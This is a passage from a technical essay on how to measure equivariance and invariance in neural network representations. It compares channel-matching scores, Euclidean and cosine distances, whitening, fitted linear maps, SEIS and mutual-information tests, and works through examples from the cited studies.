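Best-match scoring also misses equivariance in which a new channel is a combination of several old ones. For example, a quarter turn replaces the pair (T, L) from the four-pixel image with (L, −T). Suppose two channels of a layer behave this way, with each map also turning, and the two maps are uncorrelated. The new first channel matches the old second channel exactly, so it scores 1. The new second channel is the negative of the old first channel, so their correlation is −1, and its best match is the old second channel, with a correlation of 0. The layer's average score is therefore 0.5, even though it is exactly equivariant.

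Taking the absolute value of the correlation would fix the change of sign, but it would not help with blending. A turn by 45 degrees would ideally blend the two maps in equal parts, and each new map would then correlate at only about 0.71 with either old one. (Bruintjes and colleagues don't measure such turns, because their method needs transformations that carry the pixel grid exactly onto itself.)

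How often channels mix depends partly on the nonlinear function that follows each linear step. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, prove that applying an invertible linear rule before ReLU can have the same effect as applying a linear rule after it only if the first rule reorders the channels and multiplies them by positive factors. Blending fails because adding two channels before ReLU can give a different result from adding them after. With values 1 and −1, adding first gives 0, while applying ReLU first gives 1. The unexpected action in the first section's averaging example, (u, v) → (2v, u/2), is a permitted rule. Best-match scoring can detect it because correlation ignores positive factors.

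For tanh, an S-shaped activation function, a rule may also flip signs. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on photographs and penalised them for treating mirror images differently. In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters were symmetric, had a mirrored copy, or had a copy that was both mirrored and negated. A best-match score that ignores negative correlations would miss the negated copies.

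A network can also get around the nonlinearity. ReLU and GELU, a smoother relative of it, both satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so a layer with pairs of opposite filters can pass on its input unaltered for the next linear step to recombine. The transformation then need not match any reordering of the layer's channels. Shahverdi and colleagues found many such pairs in a GELU network they had trained to reproduce its input. When they fitted the best linear rule for mirroring, the remaining error was 40% after the first layer but 11% after the next linear step, compared with 2.9% and 2.2% in the corresponding tanh network. A bad score at one layer may therefore mean only that the measurement was taken before the next linear step had recombined the channels.

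### Searching the filters for rotated copies

There is a theoretical reason to expect that transforming the input reorders the channels of a network that has learned a symmetry. In a fully connected network, turning the input has the same effect as turning the first-layer filters the opposite way. If the network is invariant, turning the filters therefore leaves its function unchanged. If the function also determines the weights, except for the order of the units and perhaps their signs, the turned filters must be the original filters in a different order, possibly with some signs changed. Shahverdi and colleagues extend this argument to every layer and to equivariant networks, excluding units that don't affect the output. Mathematicians have proved the assumption about the weights for tanh networks, but it remains open for deep ReLU networks. The theorem also assumes exact equivariance,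 which trained networks only approximate.

Kvinge and colleagues had already looked for such copies, in the filters instead of the channels. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits in four ways:

- from random weights, without rotated training images
- from random weights, with rotated training images
- from weights learned on photographs, with rotated training images
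- with layers that have C8 equivariance built in.

A filter has one two-dimensional slice for each input channel. Randomly chosen slices were rotated by every multiple of 90 degrees and compared with the slices of all other filters in the same layer. The smallest Euclidean distance was kept for each chosen slice, and these distances were averaged over the convolutional layers. The average would be 0 if every filter had rotated copies.

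Only the network with built-in equivariance reached a distance of 0. Of the other three networks, the one pretrained on photographs showed a slight rise in distance during training, and the other two hardly changed. Training on rotated digits thus produced no sign of rotated copies.

Kvinge and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and say they do not disprove that such structure exists. Comparing every pairing of filters would take too much computation even for AlexNet, so they sampled slices. They also tested only the quarter turns in C8. Their distance is not normalised, so it grows with the weights even when the filters' shapes stay the same. A layer can contain tens of thousands of small slices, and some will resemble each other by chance. The identity is also one of the permitted turns, so a plain duplicate counts as a rotated copy. I would treat the result as weak evidence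 about one network on one easy task.

Bökman and Kahl used a stricter method for left–right mirroring. They mirrored all the filters in a trained network, then looked for the single reordering of each layer's channels that best aligned the mirrored network with the original, based on how similarly the channels responded across the training data. The matches are therefore one-to-one and the same for every image, which removes two faults of best-match scoring. To test the alignment, they averaged the two networks' weights and measured the loss in accuracy. If mirroring only reorders the channels, the aligned networks are identical and averaging them loses no accuracy.

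They applied this to VGG11, another convolutional network, trained on small photographs. With a penalty for treating mirror images differently, the averaged network lost only 0.2% of the accuracy, so the trained network was close to equivariant at every layer. With mirrored training images alone, the loss was 4.0%, not much better than the 5.1% from merging two separately trained networks. The AlexNets had no such penalty, which makes these results easier to reconcile with theirs. But the two studies used different transformations, networks and measures, so the findings of one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

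A strict matching can also fail. For networks with built-in mirror equivariance, the correct reordering is known, and Bökman and Kahl's method did not always find it. The main reason they observed was that many filters had become zero. Channels from such filters carry no information about the image, so there is no basis for matching them. The channelwise score can't handle them either, because the cosine similarity of an all-zero map is undefined. Channels that carry only faint noise do have a defined similarity, but each has the same weight in the average as a channel the network relies on. If 8 of 64 channels were noise with a similarity near 0, the score for any turn would be no better than about −0.875, even if the other 56 were perfect.

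### Comparing the whole latent vector

Comparing the whole latent avoids the matching problem because it tests only for invariance, and an invariant vector keeps every coordinate in its original place. However, it cannot detect any other systematic response to the transformation.

Suppose global average pooling follows the four edge detectors, replacing each map with its mean. An image with mostly top edges might then give the vector (9, 1, 1, 1), which a quarter turn changes to (1, 9, 1, 1). The mean over the orbit is (3, 3, 3, 3), and each version lies about 6.9 away from it. Comparing whole vectors correctly shows that the representation is not invariant, but it doesn't show that each quarter turn only shifts the numbers by one position. The bright square gives four equal numbers, so its deviation is 0, although its channelwise score was the worst possible. If the network kept only the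 largest of the four numbers, the first image would give 9 at every angle, and the comparison would show perfect invariance.

Pooling also limits what the comparison can show about the layers before it. Rotating a channel's map does not change its mean, so a channel that rotates with the image becomes an invariant coordinate after pooling. Scrambling the map's pixels would not change its mean either, so a good latent-space score does not show whether the convolutional layers respond to rotation in an orderly way. Comparing complete representations before pooling would not solve this, because any movement of an active region would then count as a failure of invariance.

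As with the stretched coordinate in the previous section, a single large coordinate can dominate the score even after division by M. Suppose a latent vector has 2,048 coordinates, and 2,047 of them have no invariance: they change by 1 when the image is rotated and by 1 when it is replaced with another image. The remaining coordinate does not change under rotation but differs by 100 between images. The distance between two rotated versions is √2047, or about 45, and the distance between two images is about 110. The ratio is 0.41, which suggests considerable invariance even though only one of the 2,048 coordinates is invariant.

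The normalised variance would expose the other 2,047, but Lin and colleagues' objection applies to it because, like channelwise scores, it treats units as independent. Joint measures such as CKA and Lin and colleagues' SEIS compare whole representations without requiring them to stay the same. But Schlesinger and colleagues found that when a rotation mixes the channels, SEIS, which treats positions in the map as its features, gives an exactly equivariant layer a score that indicates lost information.

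## Does it matter whether distance is Euclidean or cosine?

The choice of distance can decide which of two networks counts as more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues computed the latent-space score with both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and the two versions ranked the same networks in opposite orders. The two measures are insensitive to different changes in the vectors, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how the normalisation constant M enters the score.

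### What each measure ignores

The Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v is ‖u − v‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

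Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1 although they are about 20 apart. Adding the same vector to every point doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change the cosine. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and are 1.41 apart. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are still 1.41 apart but have a cosine of 0.995. Rotating the whole space changes neither measure.

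*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) treats the choice of distance as a hypothesis about the representation. Using Euclidean distance assumes that differences in magnitude carry meaning, whereas using cosine assumes that only direction does. Image classifiers often fall between these two cases. Suppose rotating an image by 45 degrees halves the length of its latent vector without changing the vector's direction. Only Euclidean distance reflects this change. A linear classifier without biases still picks the same class because all its scores are halved, but softmax gives that class a lower probability.

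The two measures agree on vectors of length 1. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u · v, which for such vectors is

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so every vector has the same nearest neighbours by either measure. Because the distance is squared, a cosine close to 1 makes two vectors seem closer than they are. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, a tenth of the distance between perpendicular vectors.

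Cosine also fails when the mean of an input's orbit is zero, which matters because invariance scores compare each version of the input with that mean. As the four-pixel image from the first section turns, the pair (T, L) takes the values (4, 6), (6, −4), (−4, −6) and (−6, 4). Their mean is (0, 0), which has no direction, so the cosine is undefined. Euclidean distance is still defined, and each pair lies 7.2 from the mean. Latent vectors from a ReLU have no negative coordinates, so their mean can be zero only if they are all zero.

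### How the ranking reversed

The reversal appeared in the digit networks that Kvinge and colleagues trained, ten ordinary ones and ten with built-in C8 equivariance. The equivariant networks had more invariant latent spaces by Euclidean distance, but less invariant ones by cosine similarity divided by M. They were again more invariant when the researchers measured cosine similarity within orbits without dividing by M.

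They offer two conjectures. One is that the equivariant architecture imposes a rule that holds exactly, rather than only up to a change of length. Cosine ignores length, so it may be poorly aligned with this constraint. The other is that the equivariant networks pull the versions of each image closer together, while the ordinary networks push different images further apart.

The result without M counts against the first conjecture. If ordinary networks kept the direction of latent vectors steady within each orbit and let only the length vary, they should have had the higher cosine within orbits, but they had the lower one. The second conjecture fits all three results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the average cosine between a version of an image and its orbit mean is 0.99 in network A and 0.90 in network B, and that the average cosine between different images is 0.90 in A and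 0.30 in B. Suppose also that every latent vector has length 1, so that length has no effect, that all pairs of different images are equally far apart, and that all versions of an image are equally far from their mean.

| | Network A (tight orbits) | Network B (loose orbits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine within orbits | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cosine between images (M) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Normalised cosine score | −1.1 | −3.0 |
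| Normalised cosine score, exact invariance | −1.11 | −3.33 |
| Normalised cosine score, no invariance (C8) | −1.06 | −2.07 |
| Normalised Euclidean score | 0.32 | 0.37 |

In the last four rows, lower values mean more invariance. A is more invariant by Euclidean distance and plain cosine, but B is far more invariant by normalised cosine. The reversal can therefore occur without differences in vector length, even when Euclidean distance and cosine rank every pair identically.

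This happens because dividing a similarity by M rewards a small M, whereas dividing a distance by M compares the spread of an orbit with the spread of the data. In the rows for exact invariance and no invariance, a perfectly invariant network with M at 0.90 scores −1.11, which is worse than the −2.07 of a network with M at 0.30 and no invariance. Using 1 − cos, a measure of distance, in both the numerator and the denominator removes the problem. A then scores 0.01/0.10 = 0.10 and B scores 0.10/0.70 = 0.14, which agrees with the Euclidean ranking.

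Kvinge and colleagues saw a similar pattern on data unlike the training digits. The two kinds of trained network often had comparable plain cosine scores, but the ordinary ones looked much more invariant after division by M. They infer that ordinary networks have learned to separate different images better, not to tighten each orbit. Good separation helps anyone who wants to reuse the latent space, but the normalised cosine score exaggerates this advantage.

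The score breaks down as M approaches zero, which is more likely in wide latent spaces. With a cosine of 0.90 within orbits, the score is −3 when M is 0.30 and −90 when M is 0.01, so a small sampling error in M can dominate the score. If M is negative, the ranking reverses. When M is −0.10, a cosine of 0.90 within orbits gives a score of 9 and a cosine of 0.99 gives 9.9, so the tighter orbit gets the worse score. M could not be negative in the digit networks, because their convolutional blocks end in ReLU and pooling, but many other networks have latent vectors with both positive and negative coordinates.

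Leaving M out is not a good solution either, because a raw cosine means little without a baseline. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) studied VoxMol, a convolutional network that removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. The latent vectors for different rotations of one molecule had a cosine similarity of 0.64, only slightly higher than the 0.58 between different molecules. The difference was statistically significant, but Shen and colleagues conclude that the latent space is not invariant. Without the 0.58 for comparison, 0.64 might have been taken for moderate invariance.

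### Why positive activations inflate cosine

High baselines like this arise easily when activations have a positive average. Suppose two unrelated maps have independent pixels, uniform between 0 and 1. The expected product of two matching pixels is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the expected square of a pixel is 1/3, so the cosine is about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. Adding 0.5 to every pixel raises the cosine to about 0.92, although the maps are still unrelated. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's mean, is about 0 in both cases.

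This affects the channelwise score from the previous section, which uses cosine. A layer of unrelated maps, uniformly distributed as above, would score about −0.78 for C8. That looks like substantial equivariance, since the worst possible score is −0.125. Real maps after ReLU contain many zeros, which lowers the cosine between unrelated maps. With half the pixels at zero and the rest uniform, it would be 0.375.

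Bruintjes and colleagues chose Pearson correlation for this reason, since they wanted to compare layers at different depths and the average activation varies from layer to layer. To check for the bias, they trained ResNet-44, a convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and scored its invariance to 90-degree rotation after each residual block. The correlation between these scores and activation size was 0.63 when invariance was measured with cosine and 0.11 when it was measured with Pearson correlation. The 0.63 alone would be weak evidence of bias, because activation size and invariance could both change with depth for unrelated reasons. But both sets of scores come from the same maps, so the drop to 0.11 suggests that most of the association came from using cosine.

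Subtracting the mean also discards information. If rotating an image raises a channel's activity by the same amount across the whole map, the Pearson correlation is still 1. But in a network with global average pooling, only the mean of each map reaches the latent space, so the latent vector can change considerably even when the correlation just before pooling is 1.

For whole latent vectors, the analogous correction is to subtract the dataset's average vector from each one before taking cosines. This makes division by M useless, because centred vectors sum to zero, and if N of them have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(N − 1). With the 200 inputs that Kvinge and colleagues used for M, that would be −0.005, which is negative and almost zero. After centring, it is therefore better to divide cosine distances, 1 − cos, than similarities.

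### The free choice of coordinates

Both measures also depend on the coordinates in which a network happens to express its features. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, starts from a hidden vector h that the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix D, replace h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹. The next layer then computes

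(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so the network's predictions stay the same for every input. Stretching one coordinate, as in the section on normalisation, is a special case. D can also mix coordinates. For example, the rule (a, b) → (a + b, b) turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71.

Cain tested how much this matters by inserting such matrices into a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions stayed the same, and the raw class scores differed only by rounding errors of about 0.00001. But the geometry changed, and the table gives the average change in the cosine between two inputs and the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. In the last column, D stretches one direction 20 times as much as another.

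| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 20-fold stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Neighbours kept, out of 10 | about 8.4 | about 8.4 | about 7.7 |

The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. An overlap of 0.72 means that about 16% of neighbours changed, not roughly 28% as Cain reads it, because two lists of ten that share 8.4 members have 11.6 distinct members between them, and 8.4/11.6 is 0.72. The single nearest neighbour changed more often, for 37% of inputs with the 20-fold stretch. If D stretches all directions equally, it is a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a common change of scale, and the cosines don't change.

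These experiments concern similarity between inputs, but the same argument applies to invariance. If f₁(gx) = f₁(x), then Df₁(gx) = Df₁(x), so changing coordinates preserves exact invariance. It can still change the degree of invariance, as the stretched coordinate showed. By choosing D, we could move the Euclidean score almost anywhere between the scores of the most and least invariant directions without changing any predictions.

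### Whitening

One response is to standardize the coordinates. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that the data vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors, whitening multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2). Whitening h and whitening Dh give the same vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Rotations and reflections don't change Euclidean distances or cosines, so after whitening neither measure depends on the arbitrary choice of D.

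However, whitening gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. In the Digits network, the variance along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the lowest-variance direction 49 times relative to the highest. If the lowest-variance directions hold mostly noise, the whitened score largely measures noise.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues against similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear changes. It proves that such measures give the same result for every representation whose width is at least the number of examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. Whitening can make invariance scores uninformative in the same way. Scoring 50 images in eight orientations produces 400 vectors, and whitening ResNet50's 2,048-dimensional latent space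 based on those vectors would make them all perpendicular and equally long. Two orientations of the same ship would then be as far apart as a ship and a car, and every network that was not exactly invariant would score 0.66, the value for no invariance under C8. Whitening therefore needs many more inputs than there are latent dimensions.

### Which changes of coordinates are really free?

Nonlinear functions also limit which D a network could have ended up with, but the objection assumes that any D is possible. If a hidden layer ends in ReLU, its outputs cannot be negative, but Dh often has negative coordinates. The modified network is then still a valid function, but it has an extra linear step and the original architecture could not have learned it.

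Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes can pass through common nonlinear functions. ReLU allows only reordering the coordinates and multiplying them by positive factors, as Bökman and Kahl also found. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, allows only reordering. Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on a five-layer convolutional network by applying a random matrix just before one ReLU, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the later layers. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the channels than when it rotated them. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, restrict the possible changes further because all the layers they join must use the same one.

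Reordering coordinates changes neither distance nor cosine, so for a ReLU network the objection reduces to the rescaling of single coordinates. Rescaling can change cosine similarity, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows for linear recommendation models. These models represent users and items as vectors and predict a user's interest in an item from their dot product. With one common training objective, the coordinates can be rescaled freely without changing the predictions. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale makes every pair of different items perpendicular, so that each item resembles only itself, while another choice gives quite different similarities.

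Training can remove this freedom. When Steck and colleagues instead penalised large values in the user and item vectors separately, the solution became unique except for rotations. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in deep networks, has a similar effect. Multiplying a coordinate's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the penalty, so training favours one scale. That scale need not be the one that best reflects similarity in content, a question Steck and colleagues leave open.

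Bouhsine replies that the fault lies in the training objective, not in cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, it rules out stretching the coordinates unequally, because that would change some vectors' lengths. The proof overlooks some special arrangements, such as vectors whose coordinates all have the same size, but the result holds for enough vectors in general position. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because by then any unequal stretch has changed their directions. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR, which train a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, normalise during training. But SimCLR normalises the output of a small extra network that developers usually discard, so this does not directly fix the coordinates of the layer they keep.

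Transformers leave less freedom because they normalise their hidden vectors repeatedly. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) analyses the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides this vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor called a gain. Among changes that preserve lengths and angles, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs are generally free. If the gains are first merged into the neighbouring weights, all rotations are free. None of these changes affects Euclidean distance or cosine. Stretching the coordinates unequally is not free, because it changes the root mean square by an amount that depends on the input.

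The objection is therefore weak in this part of an RMSNorm transformer. It applies again if we read the vector after the gains, because doubling a gain and halving the matching weights in the next layer doesn't change the network's output. LayerNorm, the other common method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. If a network always applies LayerNorm before reading the stream, this average has no effect on the output, so it makes sense to subtract it before measuring distances.

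Kornblith and colleagues add that training favors some coordinates over equivalent ones, even when the network is free to use any of them. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and the representations of networks trained from different random weights vary most along similar directions. The distances between examples are therefore similar across networks too. Cain shows that a network's predictions do not determine its invariance score, but not that scores vary arbitrarily among networks trained in the same way.

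### Distances in an equivariant latent space

Even with fixed coordinates, distances are hard to interpret if the latent space is equivariant instead of invariant. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, point out that such a space has a different vector for each pose of an object. The distance between two objects' vectors then depends partly on the objects and partly on their poses.

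The four pooled edge detectors from the previous section illustrate this. One image gives (9, 1, 1, 1), and a quarter turn changes this to (1, 9, 1, 1). Suppose an image of a different object in the same pose as the first gives (7, 3, 1, 1). Its Euclidean distance from the first image is 2.8, and their cosine similarity is 0.96. For the first image and its turned copy, the distance is 11.3 and the cosine similarity is 0.24. By both measures, the first image is far more similar to the image of a different object than to its own turned copy.

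This is not an error in the numerator of an invariance score, because the score should detect vectors that change with pose. But pose also affects the denominator, M. If both images are upright, M is 2.8 and the latent-space score under quarter turns is 2.1. If each image has a random orientation, the average distance between them rises to 7.9 and the score falls to 0.75, even though the network and the orbits are the same. Scores from a dataset with a standard orientation, such as upright digits, are therefore not comparable with scores from randomly oriented images, such as overhead photographs of ships.

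Hansen and colleagues define a distance that removes pose by trying every group element and keeping the smallest result:

d(z₁, z₂) = min over g of ‖z₁ − g z₂‖

By this measure, the first image is at distance 0 from its turned copy and 2.8 from the other image, however either one is turned. An alternative that takes less computation is to apply an invariant function to the latent vectors and then measure ordinary distances. If the group contains every reordering of the coordinates, sorting them gives the same distance as this measure, because the distance between two sorted vectors equals the smallest distance over all reorderings. For rotations of images, Hansen and colleagues use random linear projections that are invariant under the group. In both of their applications, a model that generates molecules and a classifier of rotated digits, the invariant vectors were more useful for later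 analysis than the original equivariant ones.

However, an invariant function can discard too much information. The only invariant linear functions of the four pooled numbers are multiples of their sum, which is 12 for both images, so the projection would map two different objects to the same point. A real latent space contains many such groups of channels, each with its own sum, so two different objects are unlikely to match on all of them. Taking the minimum over g avoids this loss, but it requires knowing how g acts on the latent space, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained network.

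## How can equivariance be measured when the hidden layer's transformation is unknown?

There are two ways to test a hidden layer for equivariance without knowing the rule by which the transformation acts on it. One is to estimate the rule from examples and check whether it works on new inputs, and the other is to test for a property that every equivariant layer must have, whatever its rule. Bökman and Kahl argue intuitively that we should expect some rule inside an equivariant network, because if the middle layers lost information about the transformation, the later layers should not be able to recover it.

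### Fitting the rule

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimate the rule. They run the first layers of a network, f, on many images x and on their transformed copies gx. They then look for a matrix A and a vector b such that f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b for every image. The result is informative only because the map is simple and the same for all images. The fit minimises

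λR(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(gxᵢ), A f(xᵢ) + b)

Here n is the number of images, ℓ measures the error of each prediction (for example, as a squared distance), R penalises complicated matrices, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The penalty matters because the fit is unreliable when there are more coordinates than images. Each row of A predicts one coordinate of f(gx) and has one weight for every coordinate of f(x). With 1,000 images and ResNet50's 2,048-dimensional latent space, each row has 2,048 weights to satisfy 1,000 equations. A perfect fit then normally exists even if we shuffle the pairs, matching each image with a turned copy of a different one. A low error on the images used for fitting is therefore not evidence of equivariance, and we have to test the map on new images.

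Lenc and Vedaldi demonstrated the problem on HOG features, an older description of images that records the strength of edges at several orientations in each small cell. They fitted maps with about a million weights on 1,000 images and tested them on 1,000 others. Plain least squares overfitted badly. Penalising large weights helped, but allowing only five non-zero weights in each row worked much better. Rotating an image by half a turn only reorders its HOG features, so a perfect map exists. Of the three methods, only the sparse fit recovered this map, with zero error on new images.

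For convolutional networks, the map has more of the geometry built in. The map first moves the features at each position to where the transformation would carry them, then applies a small bank of filters that is the same at every position and can reorder or mix the channels. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels of 13 by 13, so an unrestricted matrix would have almost 1.9 billion weights, compared with about 590,000 for a bank of 3-by-3 filters. However, the restricted fit will miss any rule that treats different parts of the image differently.

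The choice of ℓ also affects the result. Lenc and Vedaldi tried a second objective, which trains the map inside the network so that the later layers classify transformed images correctly. From the third convolutional layer of AlexNet onwards, maps trained this way gave much better classification than maps fitted to the features, but reproduced the features less closely. Fitting to the features gives weight to coordinates that the classifier hardly uses. But a map trained on labels may recover accuracy by learning something about the classes, without restoring the original features.

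A fitted map also shows which channels are invariant, since an invariant channel is best predicted by itself. Lenc and Vedaldi divide the length of a channel's row in the map by the row's length without the channel's weight on itself. If that weight is 3 and the other weights have a combined length of 4, the ratio is 5/4 = 1.25. The ratio grows as the other weights shrink. They then replace the rows with the highest ratios with rows that only rescale the channel, and count those channels as invariant if classification gets no more than 5% worse.

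### How much does the map explain?

A fitted map can be accurate simply because the representation barely changes. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) fit a matrix in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* as part of a method that breaks hidden representations into interpretable features. To check for this problem, they compare the matrix with the identity matrix, which predicts no change. They fit a single matrix M for the quarter turn, then use M² for the half turn and M³ for the three-quarter turn. They also fit M⁴ to restore the original vector. The result is closer to a true group action than four separately fitted matrices would be, because the rules for successive turns have to combine correctly.

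Their score is R², the share of the variance in the transformed representations that the prediction accounts for. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the identity's error that the fitted matrix removes.

| Network and images | R², no change | R², fitted matrix | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
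| Fully connected network, simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| ZooBot, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

Erdogan and Lucic write that, on the shapes, a learned matrix explains over 97% of the variance that results from rotating the input. This is true of the first two networks but not of the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its figure of 0.981 is the share of all the variance, most of which the identity (predicting no change) already explains. The matrix explains only 62% of the variance that results from rotation. The galaxy network's R² is also high, at 0.942, but a linear rule explains little more than a third of its response to rotation.

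### Allowing only rotations and reflections

A stricter approach allows the map only to rotate or reflect the latent space. The vectors f(xᵢ) form the columns of a matrix F, and the vectors f(gxᵢ) form the columns of F′. The Procrustes error is the smallest value of ‖QF − F′‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, which preserve lengths and angles. The singular value decomposition of F′Fᵀ gives the best Q directly, without iterative training. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes the Procrustes error as the minimal Euclidean distance after the best alignment, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) places it in a broader family of distances that ignore chosen transformations.

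Gupta, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, use a version that allows rotations but not reflections. This version can miss simple rules. For example, if a two-dimensional layer responds to a transformation by swapping its coordinates, no rotation can reproduce the response, because the swap is a reflection. They object to using a small neural network as the map, as some training methods do. Such a map can hide a complicated relationship, and applying the maps for two transformations in turn need not give the map for the combined transformation.

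An orthogonal map can't stretch the data to fit, which makes overfitting harder but not impossible. Suppose the latent space is wide, and each image's vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Some orthogonal matrix maps any such set of vectors exactly onto any other set of the same size, however the vectors are paired, so the error is zero even for shuffled pairs. A null baseline fitted to shuffled pairs reveals the overfitting, because it gets the same score as the real pairs.

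### SEIS

Lin and colleagues designed SEIS to measure equivariance and invariance separately, without specifying or fitting the hidden layer's transformation. It uses four steps to compare the channels produced by the original images with those produced by the transformed images.

1. Treat each position in a map as a feature, and each channel of each image as one observation. For 100 images and 64 channels of 14 by 14, this gives 196 features and 6,400 observations.
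2. For each of the two sets, find the directions in which the data vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. This removes directions that are mostly noise and would make the next step unstable.
3. Apply canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the original features and a weighted sum of the transformed features that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
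4. Average the results over the r pairs to get two scores.

If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair, and wᵢ and vᵢ are its two sets of weights, the scores are

S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ and S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

S_equiv measures how much of the information a linear rule can recover, and S_inv measures whether that information stays in the same place. Suppose a transformation moves every map one position to the right. A weighted sum that uses only one position in the original map correlates perfectly with a weighted sum that uses the next position to the right in the moved map, so ρ is 1. But the two sums weight different positions, so the cosine is 0.

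As printed, the formula for S_inv compares weights on the reduced directions from step 2. These directions generally differ between the two sets of maps, so the comparison only makes sense after both sets of weights are converted back to positions. The 99% threshold seems to matter less. Lin and colleagues tried values from 95% to 99.5% on one large network, and the scores changed with depth in much the same way.

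The validation test for SEIS used activations from one convolutional layer for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It transformed the activations directly instead of the images, so the correct result was known, and averaged the scores over 50 trials. With no transformation, both scores were close to 1. Shifts, changes of scale, rotations, and a combination of all three left S_equiv above 0.85 but sharply lowered S_inv. With a random baseline, both scores were close to zero.

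This test shows that SEIS can distinguish a map that has moved from one that has lost its information. However, every channel moved in the same way, so the test covered only same-equivariance. SEIS pairs channel 1 of the original image with channel 1 of the transformed image. For the four edge detectors described earlier, a quarter turn puts the turned map of channel 4 in channel 1. Each pair then contains responses to different edges, and rearranging positions cannot predict one from the other.

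This is why SEIS failed on the channel-mixing layer that Schlesinger and colleagues tested, although it gave the right answer when only the positions changed. Lin and colleagues list nonlinear relationships and layers with no clear spatial layout among its limitations, but not mixing between channels. SEIS also needs the positions in a map, so it can't score a latent vector produced by global average pooling, which removes them.

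### Do the two representations determine each other?

The method of Schlesinger and colleagues relies on the fact that every action g is reversible. If a layer f is equivariant, then f(gx) = g f(x), so f(x) determines f(gx). Reversing g recovers f(x), so f(gx) also determines f(x). If either representation does not fully determine the other, the layer is not equivariant under any transformation, linear or nonlinear.

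Information theory puts a number on the doubt. The entropy H(Y) of a quantity Y with finitely many values is −Σ p(y) log p(y), the average uncertainty about Y. H(Y|Y′) is the uncertainty that remains once Y′ is known, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) is the reduction, H(Y) − H(Y|Y′). Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides this by the average of the two entropies:

NMI(Y, Y′) = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

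Let Y = f(x) and Y′ = f(gx) for a random input x, and let NMI = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)). Mutual information is symmetric, so the numerator equals H(Y) + H(Y′) − H(Y|Y′) − H(Y′|Y). In an equivariant layer, each representation determines the other, so the last two terms are zero and NMI is 1. An NMI below 1 therefore proves that the layer is not equivariant under g.

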